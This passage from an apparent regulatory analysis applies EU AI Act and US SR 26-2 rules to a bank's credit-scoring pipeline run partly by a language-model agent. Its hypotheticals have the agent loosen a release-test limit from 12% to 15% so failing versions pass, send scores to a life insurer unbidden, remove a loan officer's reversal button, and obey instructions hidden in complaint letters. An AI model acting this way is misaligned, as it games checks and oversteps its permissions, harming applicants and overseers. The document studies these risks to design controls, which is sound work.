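SR 26-2 covers the neural network because it is neither generative nor agentic. If the pipeline uses a language model to label card payments as "groceries" or "childcare", footnote 3 excludes the language model, even though its labels feed the score. The guidance doesn't define "agentic", so a bank could argue that the program that chose the network is agentic and therefore also excluded. But a program that ranks fifty candidate networks by a fixed formula seems closer to an ordinary model-selection tool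 than to an agent.

The EU rules on who may review have not changed. Under SR 26-2, the reviewer should now know neural networks well and have had no part in building the pipeline, because its designers in effect chose the model. The loan officer must have the same power over the woman's refusal as before, but needs new training and a screen that shows which card payments lowered her score.

### An agent that rewrites the pipeline and its tests

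The bank then gives a language-model agent access to the pipeline's code. The agent reads complaints and loss reports, rewrites the code that selects data and trains models, and edits the release tests.

Many of the agent's edits, such as renaming a file, affect nothing that the AI Act regulates. The bank was relying on the release tests to separate these from the harmful ones. But if new versions keep exceeding the tests' 12% limit for self-employed customers and the agent raises that limit to 15%, the next version will pass.

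CERRE lists replacing guardrails and changing safety thresholds among the changes that may alter a system's risks. The Act doesn't expressly forbid an agent to edit tests, but the subsidiary could not show that it had planned the 15% version or that this version still complied. It would have to treat any release that depended on edited tests as a possible substantial modification and hold it until a person had assessed it.

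The agent might also change what the scores are used for, perhaps by sending them to the group's life insurer to help set premiums. Pricing life insurance is a separate high-risk use. If managers had chosen it, they would have changed the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends. But nobody at the subsidiary intended this use. CERRE sees a related problem with general-purpose systems, because the Act's rules on repurposing are written for deliberate changes of use. An authority would probably still hold the subsidiary responsible, since it gave the agent access.

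In the US, SR 26-2 still covers the scoring model that the agent produces, but not the agent itself. However, effective challenge covers a model's development, and validators are supposed to judge the quality of the evidence from that development. When an agent chose the data and wrote the tests, validators can hardly judge that evidence without examining the agent.

The OCC's framework for examiners addresses agents more directly. According to Morrison Foerster, it suggests that a bank may reassess a use after a material change, record when an agent needs human review or suspension, and give someone authority to approve it at important stages. It also suggests treating an agent's permissions as part of the "attack surface", the places where an attacker could get in. An attacker could hide instructions to the agent in a complaint letter. The framework isn't binding, but Quartz, citing Reuters,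 reported that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners now discuss AI in every routine examination and ask about lending in particular.

The reviewer at this stage has to understand software agents as well as credit, and can't rely on the agent's own account of its edits. In the case of the woman in Cork, Article 14 requires the loan officer to have the same powers however the score was produced. If the agent redesigned the loan officer's screen and removed the button that reverses a refusal, the system would no longer comply.

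### Which answers are settled

| Question | Settled by the texts | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change need a new EU assessment? | Yes, if it is unplanned and affects compliance, or if it changes the intended purpose | An unplanned switch to a neural network with card data needs one; so does a release that passed only because an agent had loosened the tests |
| What validation does the US guidance suggest? | Generally before first use, and then as often as the model and its changes warrant | One thorough validation can cover many weekly versions; a new model type counts as a new model |
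| What is outside SR 26-2? | Generative AI, agentic AI and simple fixed rules | A program that picks models by formula isn't agentic; validators should examine an agent that develops a model |
| Who may review? | In the EU, the provider's own staff, including developers; in the US, experts with sufficient independence | The independence needed grows from the first stage to the third |
| What must a person be able to do with one loan decision? | Interpret the score, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system | The bank must keep old versions, or records good enough to replace them |

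### Can an AI system be the reviewer?

By the third stage, the bank may want a second AI model to check the agent, because people couldn't carefully read hundreds of edits a week.

Under the AI Act, an AI system cannot serve as the human overseer, however accurate it is, because Articles 14 and 26 assign that role to "natural persons".

SR 26-2 is less definite about whether reviewers must be human. It assigns effective challenge to "individuals" with expertise and organisational standing. "Individuals" ordinarily means people, and it would be odd to say that a program had standing in a bank. But the agencies don't discuss AI reviewers, and their guidance isn't enforceable, so a bank that left validation entirely to an AI model would depart from the natural reading without breaking a rule.

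An AI reviewer could be less open to influence than a human one. JPMorgan's reviewers approved a risk model while the trading office was pressing them to hurry, and that kind of pressure wouldn't affect a program that blocks every version with an unfixed fault. However, whoever configures the program can lower its threshold or switch it off, so the bank still needs a person who is willing to object.

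Neither Article 14 nor SR 26-2 requires a person to approve every change. Article 14 concerns control over a system in use, and SR 26-2 lets validation vary with the pace of change. An AI reviewer may therefore read each edit, run the tests, block suspicious releases and summarise the rest for a person. Blocking a release by mistake does little harm, because the last approved version stays in use. The greater risk is that the reviewer approves a bad version, which is then used to score applicants. The reviewer may well miss what the agent missed, since AI models tend to share errors.

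The EU conformity assessment allows a similar division of work. The provider must carry it out, and only a person, company or public body can be a provider. Software can run the checks, but the subsidiary is responsible for the result. The OCC (2026) prepared its own framework in much the same way, with help from AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

### A design for the stricter reading

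On the stricter reading, the bank must be able to show at any time that it has properly assessed the version in use, and people must be able to stop that version. A six-part design would meet this standard even at the third stage.

- **Fixed limits.** The bank lists the permitted model types, data sources and uses, and the largest permitted difference from the first assessed version. The pipeline holds back anything else until people have completed a new EU assessment and a US validation.
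- **Release tests that the pipeline can't edit.** The tests and their data sit on servers to which the agent has no write access. An instruction not to edit them isn't enough. The agent may propose a new test, but a person has to add it.
- **A named person who can halt releases.** Each release waits a day, during which this person, or a deputy, can stop it without asking the lending department. They can also stop the scoring system itself, in which case loan officers assess applications by hand.
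- **Separate validation of the pipeline.** Validators with their own manager try to get bad versions past the tests, such as one that underrates the self-employed. They repeat the exercise every year, and whenever the supplier changes the language model inside the agent.
- **Logs.** For each application, the bank records the version, the data, the score, the reasons and what the loan officer did. It also records every edit and every failed test, in a place where the agent can't alter them.
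- **Rollback.** The first assessed version and the last good one stay ready to run, along with the data feeds they need.

The bank should also limit how often the agent can submit new versions for testing. Suppose the tests wrongly pass 5% of bad versions. If the agent submits twenty bad versions and the test results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The bank could allow three submissions a week, or run a second test on loans for which the agent has never received results.

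Rollback corrects only future decisions. If the system scores 2,000 applications a week and the bank notices a fault after three weeks, the bank must score 6,000 applications again. Without the logs, it wouldn't know which ones. Keeping logs for six months may also not be long enough, because many borrowers default later than that.

### Costs and the case for a lighter design

The staff time required is modest for a bank of this size. If the named person spends half a day on each weekly release (26 days a year), validators spend 60 days a year on the pipeline, and engineers spend 120 days on the separate servers and old versions, the total is 206 days a year, slightly less than one full-time employee works in 46 weeks.

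Delay could cost more. If the neural network would reduce losses by $200,000 a month and the assessment and validation took three months, the bank would forgo $600,000 in savings. It would also keep refusing some people whom the network would have accepted. The bank could release the network in Ohio once the US validation was complete and in Ireland later, but it would then have to maintain two systems.

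For weekly retraining, a lighter design is probably better. A person who looks at 52 releases a year, nearly all of them fine, will tend to stop looking closely. The bank could drop the one-day wait, automatically release ordinary versions that pass the tests, and ask the named person to examine only versions that come close to a limit. If there were five such versions a year, the person could spend two days on each and still save 16 days. A colleague from another modelling team could do the validation.

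The rules leave room for a light design. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, and SR 26-2 ties the rigour of validation to a model's importance and risk. American Banker reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the new US guidance because it made room for responsible innovation. Even a light design should keep the protected tests, the logs and the ability to roll back, because the bank can't create a record of past decisions after something has gone wrong.

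The bank could save more by reducing the agent's permissions than by reducing the checks on it. The agent could propose changes, and an engineer could decide which to accept. Updates would be slower, and a tired engineer might accept too many changes. But a person would make each change, and the bank would no longer have to prove that it could control a pipeline that edits its own tests.
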